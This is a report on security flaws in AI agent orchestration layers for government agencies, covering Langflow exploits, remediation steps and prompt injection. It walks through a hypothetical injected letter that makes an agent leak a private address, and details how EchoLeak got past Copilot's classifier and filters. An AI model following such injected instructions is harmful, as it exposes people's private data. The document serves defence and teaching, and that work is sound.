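# Security weaknesses of AI orchestration layers and recommended remediation for government agencies

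## What an orchestration layer does and why it is a target

A large language model takes in text and returns text. It cannot by itself open a mailbox, search a database or change a record. The orchestration layer is the ordinary software that an organisation has to put around a model to make it do such work. It assembles the model's input, runs the tools that the output calls for, stores state between steps and passes work between agents. An agent is a language model set up to choose and take actions through tools to complete a task. A tool call is a structured request in the model's output, such as a request to read a file or send an email, that the layer carries out.

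Official terms for the orchestration layer vary. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. Larger systems add software that orchestrates several sub-agents. The term "orchestration layer" covers both kinds of software.

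AI agents are already used in critical infrastructure and defence. On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies published advice about them in *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* ("the joint guidance").

### The parts of the layer

The orchestration layer works in a loop. At the start of each turn, input assembly combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents and a description of each available tool into one long text. The model processes this text and returns either a final answer or a tool call. The tool descriptions come from the tool registry, which lists every tool's name, purpose and parameters. These descriptions matter more than documentation does in ordinary software, because the model uses them to choose tools. The six agencies' joint guidance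 warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

Tool execution is the code that takes the call, attaches any password or key the outside system requires, performs the operation and adds the result to the next input. These passwords and keys are the layer's stored credentials. Memory keeps whatever has to outlast a turn. It may hold the state of one session or be a long-term store that the layer searches for relevant entries weeks later. Links to other agents let one agent hand a subtask to another, and some systems create new sub-agents while running.

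The model can reach the mailbox or the database only by sending a request to the orchestration layer, which is the last place the request can be refused. To be enforced, a rule such as "never open other people's files" has to be in the tool-execution code, because putting it in the model's instructions only influences what the model requests.

### One letter through a correspondence agent

Suppose a benefits agency uses an agent to read incoming mail, search case files, draft replies and update case records. Data and requests cross several trust boundaries, which are points where they pass between components with different privileges and where the receiving side should check them. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examined four agent frameworks with seven such boundaries in mind, and a single letter to the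 benefits agency can cross all seven.

1. A caseworker tells the agent to deal with the morning's mail. Her request crosses the user-to-model boundary, where the layer should establish who she is and which cases she may handle.
2. Input assembly adds an email from a claimant, who asks why a payment stopped and attaches a spreadsheet. This is the external-content-to-model boundary: a stranger's words now sit in the same text as the agency's instructions.
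3. The model returns a tool call to search the case files for the claimant's reference number. At the model-to-tool boundary the layer decides whether this task justifies this tool with these parameters.
4. The search tool opens documents on the agency's file server, across the agent-to-filesystem boundary. The layer has to confirm that each path leads into the claimant's own folder, and that it still does at the moment of opening.
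5. To add up the payments in the spreadsheet, the model writes a few lines of code and the layer runs them. This crosses the agent-to-execution-environment boundary, and the harm that bad code could do depends on what else the machine can reach.
6. The layer saves a note that the claimant has reported a new address. At the agent-to-memory boundary, a claim from an email becomes something that later sessions may treat as the agency's own knowledge.
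7. The correspondence agent passes the new address to a records agent, which alone can write to the case database. At the agent-to-agent boundary the layer has to verify which agent sent the request and whether that agent had the authority to make it.
8. The model drafts a reply, and the caseworker reads and approves it. Sending the reply is another tool call, so it crosses the model-to-tool boundary again.

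Lazer and colleagues separate three concerns at these points. Identity covers who is making a request and whether anything has verified that claim. Authorization covers which operations and resources the requester may use. Trust propagation covers whether the origin of a request or piece of information remains visible as it moves between components. The new address shows how trust propagation can fail even when identity and authorization are in order. The records agent receives a well-formed request from an agent it should accept requests from. Unless the layer has kept a label on the data, the request does not show that the address came only from an unverified email.

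### The products on the market

Few agencies will write all of this from scratch. They can use four kinds of product, which have weak points in different places.

Code libraries such as LangChain, LangGraph and AutoGen give programmers ready-made parts for their own applications. LangChain runs a loop between a model and its tools. LangGraph arranges the work as a graph of steps and can save checkpoints, and AutoGen passes messages between named agents. All three offer ways to restrict tools or require approval, but Lazer and colleagues caution that a framework can support such a control without enforcing it automatically, so the application's developers have to configure it. Similarly, agent names and session numbers label a component but do not necessarily prove what it is. The fourth framework in their comparison, OpenClaw, is a complete agent runtime with its own message gateway and persistent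 workspaces.

Visual workflow builders such as Langflow and n8n let staff create a workflow by connecting boxes in a web browser, and a server then runs the workflow. They require little programming skill, so their use spreads easily beyond the IT department. Cyberbase's *CISA Adds Langflow and Apex One to KEV*, a blog post by a vendor with a commercial interest, groups the two with other low-code platforms that hold credentials for several cloud services. Some of these servers also accept custom code, and flaws in how Langflow restricts this feature have given outsiders access.

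A model gateway such as LiteLLM sits between an organisation's applications and its model suppliers. It holds the API keys, forwards the applications' requests to the suppliers and tracks usage.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications, which act as clients, to tools and data, which sit behind servers. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 and has since named ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code among the products that use it, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. The US National Security Agency's (NSA) *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), hereafter the NSA sheet, uses a travel assistant to show the route of a request. The user interface passes the traveller's prompt to the model, which formulates a structured request. The client library translates the request into a protocol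 message, the server matches the message to a registered tool, and the tool's result returns along the same chain. Much of the security along this chain depends on whoever implements the protocol, because it leaves many protections optional.

The benefits agency could easily have all four. Its developers might use LangGraph to control the order of steps, LiteLLM to reach the model, and MCP servers to reach the mailbox and the case files. A colleague's Langflow prototype might also have been left running on a test machine.

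### Why attackers go after it

The review *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's security guidance emphasizes delegated tool authority, mixed-trust inputs and shared state. The correspondence agent has all three.

The claimant's email and the agency's instructions reach the model as a single stream of text. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when it arrives in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page. The joint guidance describes a phishing email with malicious prompts that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Anyone who can email the benefits agency can attempt something similar without having an account on its systems or breaking into them first.

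The damage an injection can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do. In a hypothetical case from the six agencies, an organisation gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contract repositories to streamline approvals. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, modifies contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. Security specialists call this pattern a confused deputy, in which an attacker without the necessary privileges tricks a trusted program into using its own. The standard precaution is least privilege, which means giving each user, agent or program only the access its task needs. The correspondence agent, for example, would have access only to the file of the claimant whose letter is open.

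The stored credentials make the layer an even more valuable target. According to the joint guidance, users' prompts, internal documents and the keys for connected services accumulate in one system, which makes it "an attractive target". Covington, a law firm that summarised the guidance for clients, likewise notes that agents often pool permissions across many tools, so one compromise can open many systems.

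An attacker who wants those credentials may not need to manipulate the model. NIST distinguishes flaws that agent systems share with other software, such as faulty authentication, from risks that come with the model, such as hostile or poisoned data, planted backdoors and harmful behaviour by a model that nobody has tampered with. NIST's request covers only these newer risks, but an agency that runs an orchestration server also has to deal with the older software flaws. The most serious of those is remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs of their choice on someone else's server. On an orchestration server, the attacker may also get the credentials for every connected system.

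Each publicly catalogued software flaw has a public identifier called a CVE number. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds flaws with evidence of real attacks to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which it established in 2021 (SecurityWeek, *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*). The catalog now includes flaws in orchestration products such as LiteLLM, which was among the seven entries CISA added on 2 September 2026. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) described AI gateways as increasingly high-value attack surfaces.

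Attackers have also adopted agents. CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) reports numerous such incidents at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. According to CISA, the attackers use the same techniques and look for the same flaws as before, but they work faster and attack more targets. The alert covers attacks that use agents, not attacks on them, but it matters to anyone with an exposed orchestration server because faster and broader searches leave less time to fix a known flaw before somebody finds it.

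### Advice and binding orders

The joint guidance has six authors: ASD's ACSC, CISA, the NSA, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and in particular for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents built on language models. It is advice. CISA (2026) announced it as a set of recommendations, and no agency breaks a rule by ignoring it. Its authors sort the risks into five categories:

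- Privilege: an agent has more access than its task needs, and whoever gains control of the agent gains that access.
- Design and configuration: insecure choices at set-up leave openings, for example when software checks a permission once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour: an agent acts in ways its designers did not intend, because of a misread goal, a shortcut or an attacker's manipulation.
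- Structure: the connections between agents, tools and outside components let a single fault or compromise spread.
- Accountability: long chains of automated decisions and fragmented logs make it hard to establish what caused an action and who answers for it.

One attack can involve several of these risks. A malicious letter to the benefits agency would manipulate the correspondence agent's behaviour, do harm in proportion to that agent's privileges, and reach the case database through the structure that links it to the records agent. The paper's general advice is never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out the correspondence agent, because case files are sensitive.

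The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center released the NSA sheet on 20 May 2026 (NSA, 2026). It is also advice, written primarily for national security systems, the Department of War and the defense industrial base, though the NSA permits wider sharing. The joint guidance, which the NSA also signed, tells organisations to manage agent security within their existing cyber security frameworks and to apply proven principles. The NSA sheet differs somewhat in tone. It calls traditional measures necessary but describes risks that established defence strategies "do not adequately address". The two positions are compatible, but a security team that relied only on the joint guidance might conclude that it needs to do little more than extend its current controls to a new kind of software.

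NIST's documents on the subject are at an earlier stage. In January, NIST issued a request with questions for developers and researchers, which closed for comments on 9 March 2026. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and four co-authors, 2026) is a draft taxonomy and glossary of attacks and mitigations, open for comment until 18 December. The draft uses "SI systems" where earlier editions used "AI systems", and CISA's November alert spells out SI as "super intelligence".

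Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (BOD 26-04), which CISA (2026) issued on 10 June 2026, sets deadlines for fixing vulnerabilities according to their risk. The US Code (govinfo) defines a binding operational directive as "a compulsory direction to an agency". BOD 26-04 binds federal civilian agencies, and CISA offers it to everyone else as a model. The exceptions, listed on CISA's *Cybersecurity Directives* page, are national security systems and certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence community. These overlap with the systems that the NSA sheet addresses.

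The mandatory requirements are therefore narrow. If the benefits agency belongs to the US federal civilian government, it must fix an exploited LiteLLM flaw by the deadline that BOD 26-04 sets. No patching deadline applies to the agency's decision to let its correspondence agent read every case file, because that decision is not a product flaw and would not normally receive a CVE number. The agency has only the advice in the joint guidance and the NSA sheet for that decision.

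## Workflow servers that run code for outsiders

The benefits agency's Langflow prototype, still running on a test machine, is a web server that executes Python programs. An outsider who can reach it over the network may be able to run their own programs on it. Attackers have exploited at least thirteen Langflow flaws. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, lists twelve, eleven of them new to the list in 2026. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, SecurityWeek, 2026) reported attacks on another in September.

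### Why the server runs code at all

Each box in a Langflow workflow, or flow, runs a piece of Python code. Users can write their own box if no ready-made one does the task. The server therefore has to run code that somebody typed into a browser, which it does using exec, a built-in Python function that runs any text it receives as a program.

Browsers and other programs send requests to the server's endpoints, web addresses that each handle one job. According to SonicWall, a network security company, one endpoint checked the Python that users wrote for custom boxes for syntax and import errors before they saved it. The check had to work while people were typing, and the endpoint required no account, key or session. It also executed the code it was checking. In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Sunkavally (2025) reported for the security firm Horizon3.ai that an outsider could use the endpoint to take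 over a Langflow server completely.

That flaw is CVE-2025-3248, and version 1.3.0 fixed it by adding a login check. The endpoint still executed code afterwards, but only for people with accounts. Staff send such requests in normal use of the product, and the vulnerability was that strangers could also send them to execute code remotely.

Agent libraries had a related problem earlier. In 2023, a LangChain component for arithmetic asked a model to turn a question into Python and ran the answer with exec, so a user could word a question to run code of their choice (CVE-2023-29374). LLMSmith, a research project that searched agent frameworks for such flaws, found 19 that allowed remote code execution in 11 frameworks, according to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026). Dehghantanha recommends treating the model as an untrusted code generator and validating its output before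 anything runs it. That advice would not have protected Langflow's code-checking endpoint, because the attacker's code came directly from the network, not from a model.

### The exploited flaws and their deadlines

The table gives the main Langflow flaws in the order in which CISA added them to the KEV catalog, with the unlisted one last.

| Flaw | Root cause | Login needed | Added to KEV | Federal deadline | Fixed in |
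|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | The code-checking endpoint executes any Python it receives | No | 5 May 2025 | 26 May 2025 | 1.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | The public build endpoint accepts a flow definition from the visitor and executes its code | No | 25 March 2026 | 8 April 2026 | 1.9.0 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Cross-origin settings and a weak session cookie let a malicious web page obtain a user's tokens | No account, but a signed-in user has to open the page | 21 May 2026 | 4 June 2026 | 1.7.0 or 1.9.3 (sources differ) |
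| CVE-2026-55255 | The server looks up a flow by its ID without checking who owns it | Yes | 7 July 2026 | 10 July 2026 | 1.9.1 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | A second input to the code-checking endpoint also leads to execution | No | 21 July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 1.9.0 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Automatic login gives any caller an administrator's token, which opens the code-checking endpoint | No, on default settings | 4 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | 1.10.1 |
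| CVE-2026-0768 | The code-checking endpoint does not properly validate submitted code | No | Not listed as of 30 October 2026 | None | CVE description names no version |

Most of the listing dates and deadlines come from CISA's own entries. Several public databases reproduce these entries, including the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the open database GCVE and, for the cross-origin flaw, *CVE-2025-34291 (GCVE-0-2025-34291)* from CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre. For CVE-2026-0770, the listing date comes from VulnCheck's table and the deadline comes from posts collected in SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-0770*.

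Secondary reports are less reliable. *Langflow Becomes First AI Agent Platform Added to CISA's Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* (Callahan, 2026) describes the July 2026 entry as the first, but CISA had listed CVE-2025-3248, also a Langflow vulnerability, fourteen months earlier.

For CVE-2025-34291, *Langflow account takeover RCE exploited*, an unsigned bulletin, gives 1.7.0 as the fixed version, while CISA's entry links to release 1.9.3. For CVE-2026-55255, NVD first gave the fixed version as 1.9.2 and then corrected it to 1.9.1, the version in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Langflow security advisory (AV26-670)* (2026).

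Federal agencies had 21 days to fix the first flaw, 14 days for each of the next two, and three days for each of those CISA listed after BOD 26-04 tied deadlines to risk. The deadline starts only when CISA lists a flaw, which can be months after attacks begin. VulnCheck, which keeps its own list of exploited flaws, added CVE-2025-34291 on 23 January 2026, almost four months before CISA did, and added CVE-2026-0770 five months before CISA.

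CISA has not listed six of VulnCheck's twelve flaws. It has also not listed CVE-2026-0768, which lets attackers run code as root, the most powerful account on the machine, according to *CVE-2026-0768* (2026), an entry by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The security vendor Aviatrix describes attackers using it to steal OpenAI keys, AWS secrets and administrators' tokens. An agency that patched only what CISA had listed would have had no deadline for fixing any of these flaws.

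### A public endpoint that accepts a stranger's workflow

Langflow users can publish a flow, for example as a chatbot, for visitors without accounts to use. Visitors start it through the public build endpoint, which by design has no login check. Normally the visitor's request names a flow and the server loads its definition from the database. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33017*, the request could also include an optional data field containing a flow definition. When it did, the server built the visitor's definition instead of the stored one and passed any Python in it to exec without a sandbox.

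The server mistakenly let visitors choose a public flow's definition as well as start the flow. Requiring a login, the remedy for the 2025 flaw, would have shut out the people public flows are meant for.

HackerNoon's *CVE-2026-33017*, written by the flaw's discoverer, reports that an attacker needed only the ID of a public flow, which a shared chatbot link can reveal. If automatic login was on, as it was by default, the attacker didn't need an existing public flow, because they could obtain an administrator's token and publish one. The attack worked in all six of the discoverer's tests on version 1.7.3.

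Langflow's advisory appeared on GitHub at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026. Within hours, the security company Sysdig had set up honeypots, which are decoy servers, running the vulnerable software. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) dates the first attack to 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours after the advisory. No exploit code was public yet, so the attackers must have worked from the advisory, which named the vulnerable endpoint and described how code could be injected.

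The first four network addresses all sent the same short test to see whether the server would run a command. Sysdig suspects that a single operator was behind all four. Attackers with their own scripts then listed directories and tried to download further malware. Almost 25 hours after the advisory, one of these attackers copied the server's environment variables, settings that in a typical Langflow installation hold database connection strings, API keys and cloud credentials. The same attacker also searched for database and configuration files and read the secrets in them.

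Sysdig sells software that detects such intrusions, and its timings came from watching its own decoys. The timings are good evidence of how fast attackers move, but they don't show how many victims there were. *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255* (Clark, 2026), a later analysis for the company, put the number of servers under attack through this flaw at about 7,000 and mentioned thefts of AWS keys.

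The official process took much longer. NVD received its record of the flaw on 20 March, and CISA's deadline of 8 April fell 22 days after the advisory. An agency that met the deadline could still have been exposed for three weeks to an attack that requires only a single web request.

### A malicious page that borrows a user's session

CVE-2025-34291 begins in an employee's browser. A browser normally prevents a page on one website from reading another site's responses. A server can relax this rule through its cross-origin settings, which list the outside sites that may read them. Langflow's settings allowed every site, even for requests that carried a user's credentials. Obsidian Security's *CVE-2025-34291*, by the researchers who found the flaw, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34291* (2025) describe how an attacker could combine this with two other weaknesses:

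1. An employee signs in to Langflow. The browser stores a cookie containing a refresh token, which can obtain new session tokens without another password. The cookie's SameSite=None setting lets the browser attach it to requests that other websites trigger.
2. The employee opens a malicious page in the same browser. A script on the page sends a request to Langflow's refresh endpoint, and the browser adds the cookie. The endpoint has no protection against forged requests of this kind.
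3. Langflow returns fresh tokens. Because its cross-origin settings trust every site, the malicious page can read them.
4. The attacker presents the tokens as the employee and uses Langflow's built-in ability to run code.

The last step works as designed, because the employee is entitled to run code on the server and the tokens are genuine. Since the product has a code feature, the chain exposes the whole machine rather than just one person's account. A firewall may not help much, since the forged request comes from the employee's browser, which may well be inside the agency's network.

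### Running another user's workflow

Langflow lets other programs call a flow as they would call a language model, identifying it by name or ID. Versions before 1.9.1 checked that the flow belonged to the caller only if the caller used its name, so any user with a login could run another user's flow by using its ID (CVE-2026-55255). The flow runs with its owner's credentials, which makes it a confused deputy. If the benefits agency shared its server with a tax office, a tax clerk could run the flow that searches claimants' files.

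The IDs are too long and random to guess, so an attacker has to obtain them. On 25 June 2026 Clark's team watched an operator request a Langflow server's list of flows, then twenty seconds later send back IDs from that list with the instruction "leak api keys". Clark does not report whether the server returned any keys. The operator had also tested the automatic login, which can meet the account requirement on servers where it is left on.

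The operator who sent these two requests put more effort into CVE-2026-33017, spending several rounds trying to install malware, although that flaw has the lower severity score (9.3 out of 10, against the ownership flaw's 9.9 in Clark's account). On a server that only one team uses, code execution already gives an attacker everything the ownership flaw could. Clark therefore argues for patching CVE-2026-33017 first, since it is easier to exploit, except on shared platforms that isolate each customer's code. On those platforms, the ownership flaw gives an attacker direct access to another customer's workflows, and the request looks ordinary apart from the wrong ID. A government department that hosts Langflow for several agencies would be in that position.

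### What two attackers did on VulnCheck's decoys

VulnCheck also deliberately exposed real, vulnerable Langflow servers as honeypots. Reiter and colleagues report more than 15,000 successful attacks on them through CVE-2025-3248, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027. Besides its honeypots, VulnCheck could see hundreds of vulnerable Langflow hosts still active on the internet, with the largest concentration in the United States.

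On 12 May 2026, VulnCheck set up a server running Langflow 1.6.9 with automatic login. Eight days later, an attacker seeking credentials was typing commands on it. The attacker got in through CVE-2026-5027, a flaw that lets an uploaded file be saved outside its intended folder, and added proxy software, a remote-access tool and a scheduled job that ran a script every hour. On 30 May, a credential harvester ran for about 20 seconds and sent what it collected to an outside server.

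The other attacker wanted computing power. They got in on 22 April through CVE-2025-3248, a year after Horizon3.ai had urged users to upgrade. By the end of May they were mining cryptocurrency, and on 10 June they switched off the machine's audit log. Two weeks later they used a second Langflow flaw to plant more files, scanned for new targets and moved on to another host.

Upgrading Langflow alone would not have removed either attacker's access, because the hourly job and the remote-access tool are outside Langflow, and a stolen key works until someone revokes it.

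### Version 1.13.0 and flaws in similar products

Every version in the table's last column is now out of date. On 28 October 2026 IBM, which owns Langflow, disclosed two critical flaws in all releases from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. One lets attackers bypass authentication (CVE-2026-93680), the other lets them run arbitrary code (CVE-2026-110186), and neither requires an account. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reported on 2 November that the only fix is version 1.13.0, released on 22 October.

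Neither flaw was in the KEV catalog on 30 October. Metasploit, a public toolkit for testing attacks, already had a module for the authentication bypass. The module connects to a Langflow server's MCP endpoint without credentials and lists the available tools, but does not run code.

IBM's bulletin also covers a flaw in Langflow's AI assistant. Someone with a low-privileged account could make the assistant generate or submit component code that runs operating system commands. This resembles the early LangChain flaw, in which generated code also ran on the machine. The next day, IBM published records for 29 more Langflow flaws.

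Other workflow products have had similar problems. In January 2026, the workflow builder n8n had a flaw that allowed a full takeover and received the maximum severity score of 10.0, according to Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns*. eSecurity Planet reported that the September batch of KEV entries that included LiteLLM also had flaws in Kestra, a platform for scheduling and running workflows, and Starlette, a Python toolkit for building web servers. Because Starlette comes inside other products, an agency that searches its inventory only for product names could easily miss it.

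### Emergency steps for an exposed server

The agency first has to find its servers. Cal-CSIC's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability Identifed in LangFlow*, an advisory from California's cybersecurity centre, notes that Langflow often runs on developers' workstations, internal application servers, containers and cloud machines. If one of them has been reachable from the internet, these steps apply, in this order:

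1. **Patch or disconnect.** Upgrade to 1.13.0, or take the server off the network until somebody can. IBM offers no workaround for the October flaws, and CISA's catalog entries tell agencies to stop using a product for which no mitigation is available. Before upgrading, staff should back up the database, the secret key and uploaded files. They should also prepare an account with a password, because 1.13 turns automatic login off by default. Anyone locked out afterwards should follow Langflow's recovery instructions, since deleting or reinstalling the software can permanently remove the flows.
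2. **Remove it from the internet.** Sysdig advises putting Langflow behind a firewall or a proxy that requires a login. This applies to a patched server too, given how soon attacks followed the March advisory.
3. **Restrict the endpoint.** For CVE-2026-33017, administrators who could not upgrade could block the address /api/v1/build_public_tmp or disable public flows. For CVE-2026-9198, Safe Security's *CVE-2026-9198* recommends switching off automatic login and setting real administrator credentials. Each measure closes one known route, so neither replaces the upgrade.
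4. **Rotate every stored secret.** Staff should cancel and replace the model keys, database passwords and cloud credentials in environment variables, in configuration files and in the flows themselves. This comes after the server is closed, because an attacker who still has access can collect the replacements. Short-lived credentials would leave less to replace.
5. **Inspect outbound traffic.** Attackers in Sysdig's March campaign ran a command on the server and sent the output to an outside address. Firewall records may show connections to unusual ports or to known callback services. They are also safer evidence than the server's own logs, which an intruder can switch off. If the traffic or a search of the machine turns up an implant, the agency should rebuild the server from a clean copy.

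Techzine suggests rotating secrets if suspicious activity appears, while Sysdig recommends it as a precaution for any server that was publicly exposed. The evidence from the decoys supports Sysdig's advice. A harvester that finishes in 20 seconds may leave little to notice, and VulnCheck's second attacker had disabled the audit log.

### Why repeated patching has not ended the problem

Four of the seven flaws in the table lead to the code-checking endpoint, and a fifth uses a stolen session to reach Langflow's code feature. The fixes changed who could reach exec and how, but left exec in place because custom boxes depend on it. Each new way around the login has therefore let outsiders run code again.

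For much of this time, the login itself was weak. Langflow's automatic login, which was on by default up to version 1.12.8, signs users in as administrators without asking for a password. According to the setting's description in the code, it "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments". NVD's *CVE-2026-9198 Detail* reports that in versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, any caller could get an administrator's token from the automatic login and use it at the code-checking endpoint. On a default installation, an attacker therefore needed one extra request to get past the login check that fixed CVE-2025-3248. IBM describes one of the October flaws as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control", so a later repair to this feature also fell short.

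Careless login code does not seem to be the cause. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking AI Orchestration* describes how a team examined Langflow's authentication functions, found no issues and turned to the endpoints that do not use them. Langflow has such endpoints partly because its makers want outsiders to use published flows. Reiter and colleagues point out that the product offers a shareable playground where visitors can run a flow without an account or an API key, which makes a server more likely to end up on the open internet.

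Many operators also patch late or not at all. Sysdig puts the median time to deploy a patch at about 20 days, while the attackers in March needed only 20 hours. It also says that data science teams run many Langflow servers outside the usual patching schedule. The benefits agency's prototype would fit that description, since the colleague who built it may not know that it needs updates.

Version 1.13 turns automatic login off by default. This goes further than patching another single endpoint, because new installations no longer grant administrator rights automatically. Older servers remain exposed if nobody upgrades them, as do servers where an administrator turns the feature back on. After login, user-written code still runs on a machine that may also hold the keys to other systems. Limiting that damage requires a sandbox that separates the code from the keys and the network.

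## How untrusted text turns into unwanted actions

The Langflow attackers needed a server with a software flaw, but an outsider may need only the benefits agency's email address to misuse its correspondence agent through prompt injection, even if staff have patched every product.

### One input for instructions and letters

The layer combines the developer's instructions (for example, never to discuss other people's cases), the caseworker's request and each letter it fetches into one text. At every turn, software converts this text into tokens, the short pieces that a model processes. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats until it has produced an answer or a tool call.

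The layer uses special markers to separate the developer's text from a user's request or a tool result, and developers train models to give some parts priority over others. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the letter, and the model has only learned from examples to treat the marked parts differently. Nothing in the prediction step prevents a sentence in the letter from having the same effect as a sentence from the developer.

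The model can't disregard every instruction in a letter either, because the agency wants the agent to act on some of them, such as "Please send the form to my new address." Whether a request is legitimate depends on who wrote it and what that person is entitled to, and the text proves neither. Dehghantanha therefore advises operators to assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

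### A letter that opens somebody else's file

Suppose a man wants to find his former wife, who has moved and kept her address from him. He receives benefits himself and knows her case number.

1. He emails the agency to ask why a payment stopped. Further down, he adds a paragraph that reads like office procedure: the two cases are linked, so the reply has to confirm the current address on the other file.
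2. The layer appends his email to the input, below the caseworker's request.
3. The model returns a tool call to search the case files for the wife's number.
4. The layer checks that the search tool exists, that the number has the right format and that the agent may search case files. It then runs the search and adds the result, with her address, to the input.
5. The model drafts a reply that answers the payment question and confirms the address, and requests the email tool to send it.

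A caseworker who has to approve outgoing mail might notice the address, or might assume it is routine. The agent makes each of these kinds of tool call every day. The instruction never to discuss other people's cases was in the input throughout, but no code enforced it.

Three conditions make this possible: the agent can reach private data, it reads content from untrusted people, and it has a way to send data out. Simon Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. The correspondence agent has to read strangers' letters and answer them, so the agency can hardly remove the second or third condition. It can limit the first by applying least privilege to the case files. Restricting replies to the claimant's registered email address would not help here, because the claimant is the one stealing the data.

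The three conditions describe data theft, but an agent that can alter records is at risk whenever it reads untrusted content. An injected instruction can do harm without sending any data out, for example by changing the bank account on a case record.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Researchers carried out this kind of theft on a widely used product in 2025. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant passages from their mail, files and Teams chats. Aim Labs, the research arm of the company Aim Security, found that a single email from outside could make Copilot leak what it had retrieved. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how the attack (CVE-2025-32711) got past one safeguard after another:

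1. **Retrieval.** Copilot reads an email only if it seems relevant to the employee's question. The researchers wrote one long email with many sections, each posing as a guide to a common office topic such as leave, and repeated their instructions in every section. A question on any of these topics could bring up a matching passage.
2. **The injection classifier.** Microsoft screened incoming text for prompt injection. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through.
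3. **The choice of data.** The email asked for the most sensitive information in the model's context, to be placed inside a web address. The attacker didn't need to know what the employee's files contained, because the model made the selection.
4. **The link filter.** Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter recognised only the usual notation. The researchers used another valid one.
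5. **The click.** They changed the link into an image. A browser loads images automatically, so the employee did not have to click anything.
6. **The list of allowed sites.** Copilot's page could load images only from approved domains. One of them hosted a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any address it receives, and this service passed the data on to the attacker's server.

The email also asked its "recipient" not to mention it, citing compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer did not reveal where the instructions came from.

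Aim Labs reported the attack in January 2025. According to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. It rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while NVD rated it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

EchoLeak is therefore evidence that the attack worked on a production system, though there is no evidence of victims. Reddy and Gujral write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical until then. Willison disagrees because he had already seen the same kind of leak in a dozen products. EchoLeak was new in that the target did not have to click on anything or point Copilot to the malicious email.

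An agency that used Copilot had no update to install, and Ravia, whose company sells protective software for AI, knows of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Shadowleak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent with access to Gmail, would have been hard for an agency to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* explains that the stolen data left from the provider's servers, so the outgoing request might never appear in the customer's monitoring.

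The flaws in steps 4 and 6 were ordinary software bugs, which a vendor can find and fix. The classifier is harder to fix because an attacker can keep rewording the same request. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. This stops data from leaving by this route, but a differently worded email could still get its instructions to the model.

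### Filters, training and measured success rates

Classifiers like Microsoft's are among the defences that try to keep the model from following the instruction. Developers also train models to rank the developer's and user's instructions above anything in retrieved text. The orchestration layer can support this by wrapping outside content in tags that mark it as data. The model can still follow instructions inside the tags, so Reddy and Gujral overstate what tags can do when they present them as a way to enforce "a hard separation".

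Training has made models considerably more resistant to prompt injection during 2026. Anthropic publishes attack success rates by setting and number of attempts. The table combines figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat with later figures from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and the Japanese site TechFeed.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
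| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
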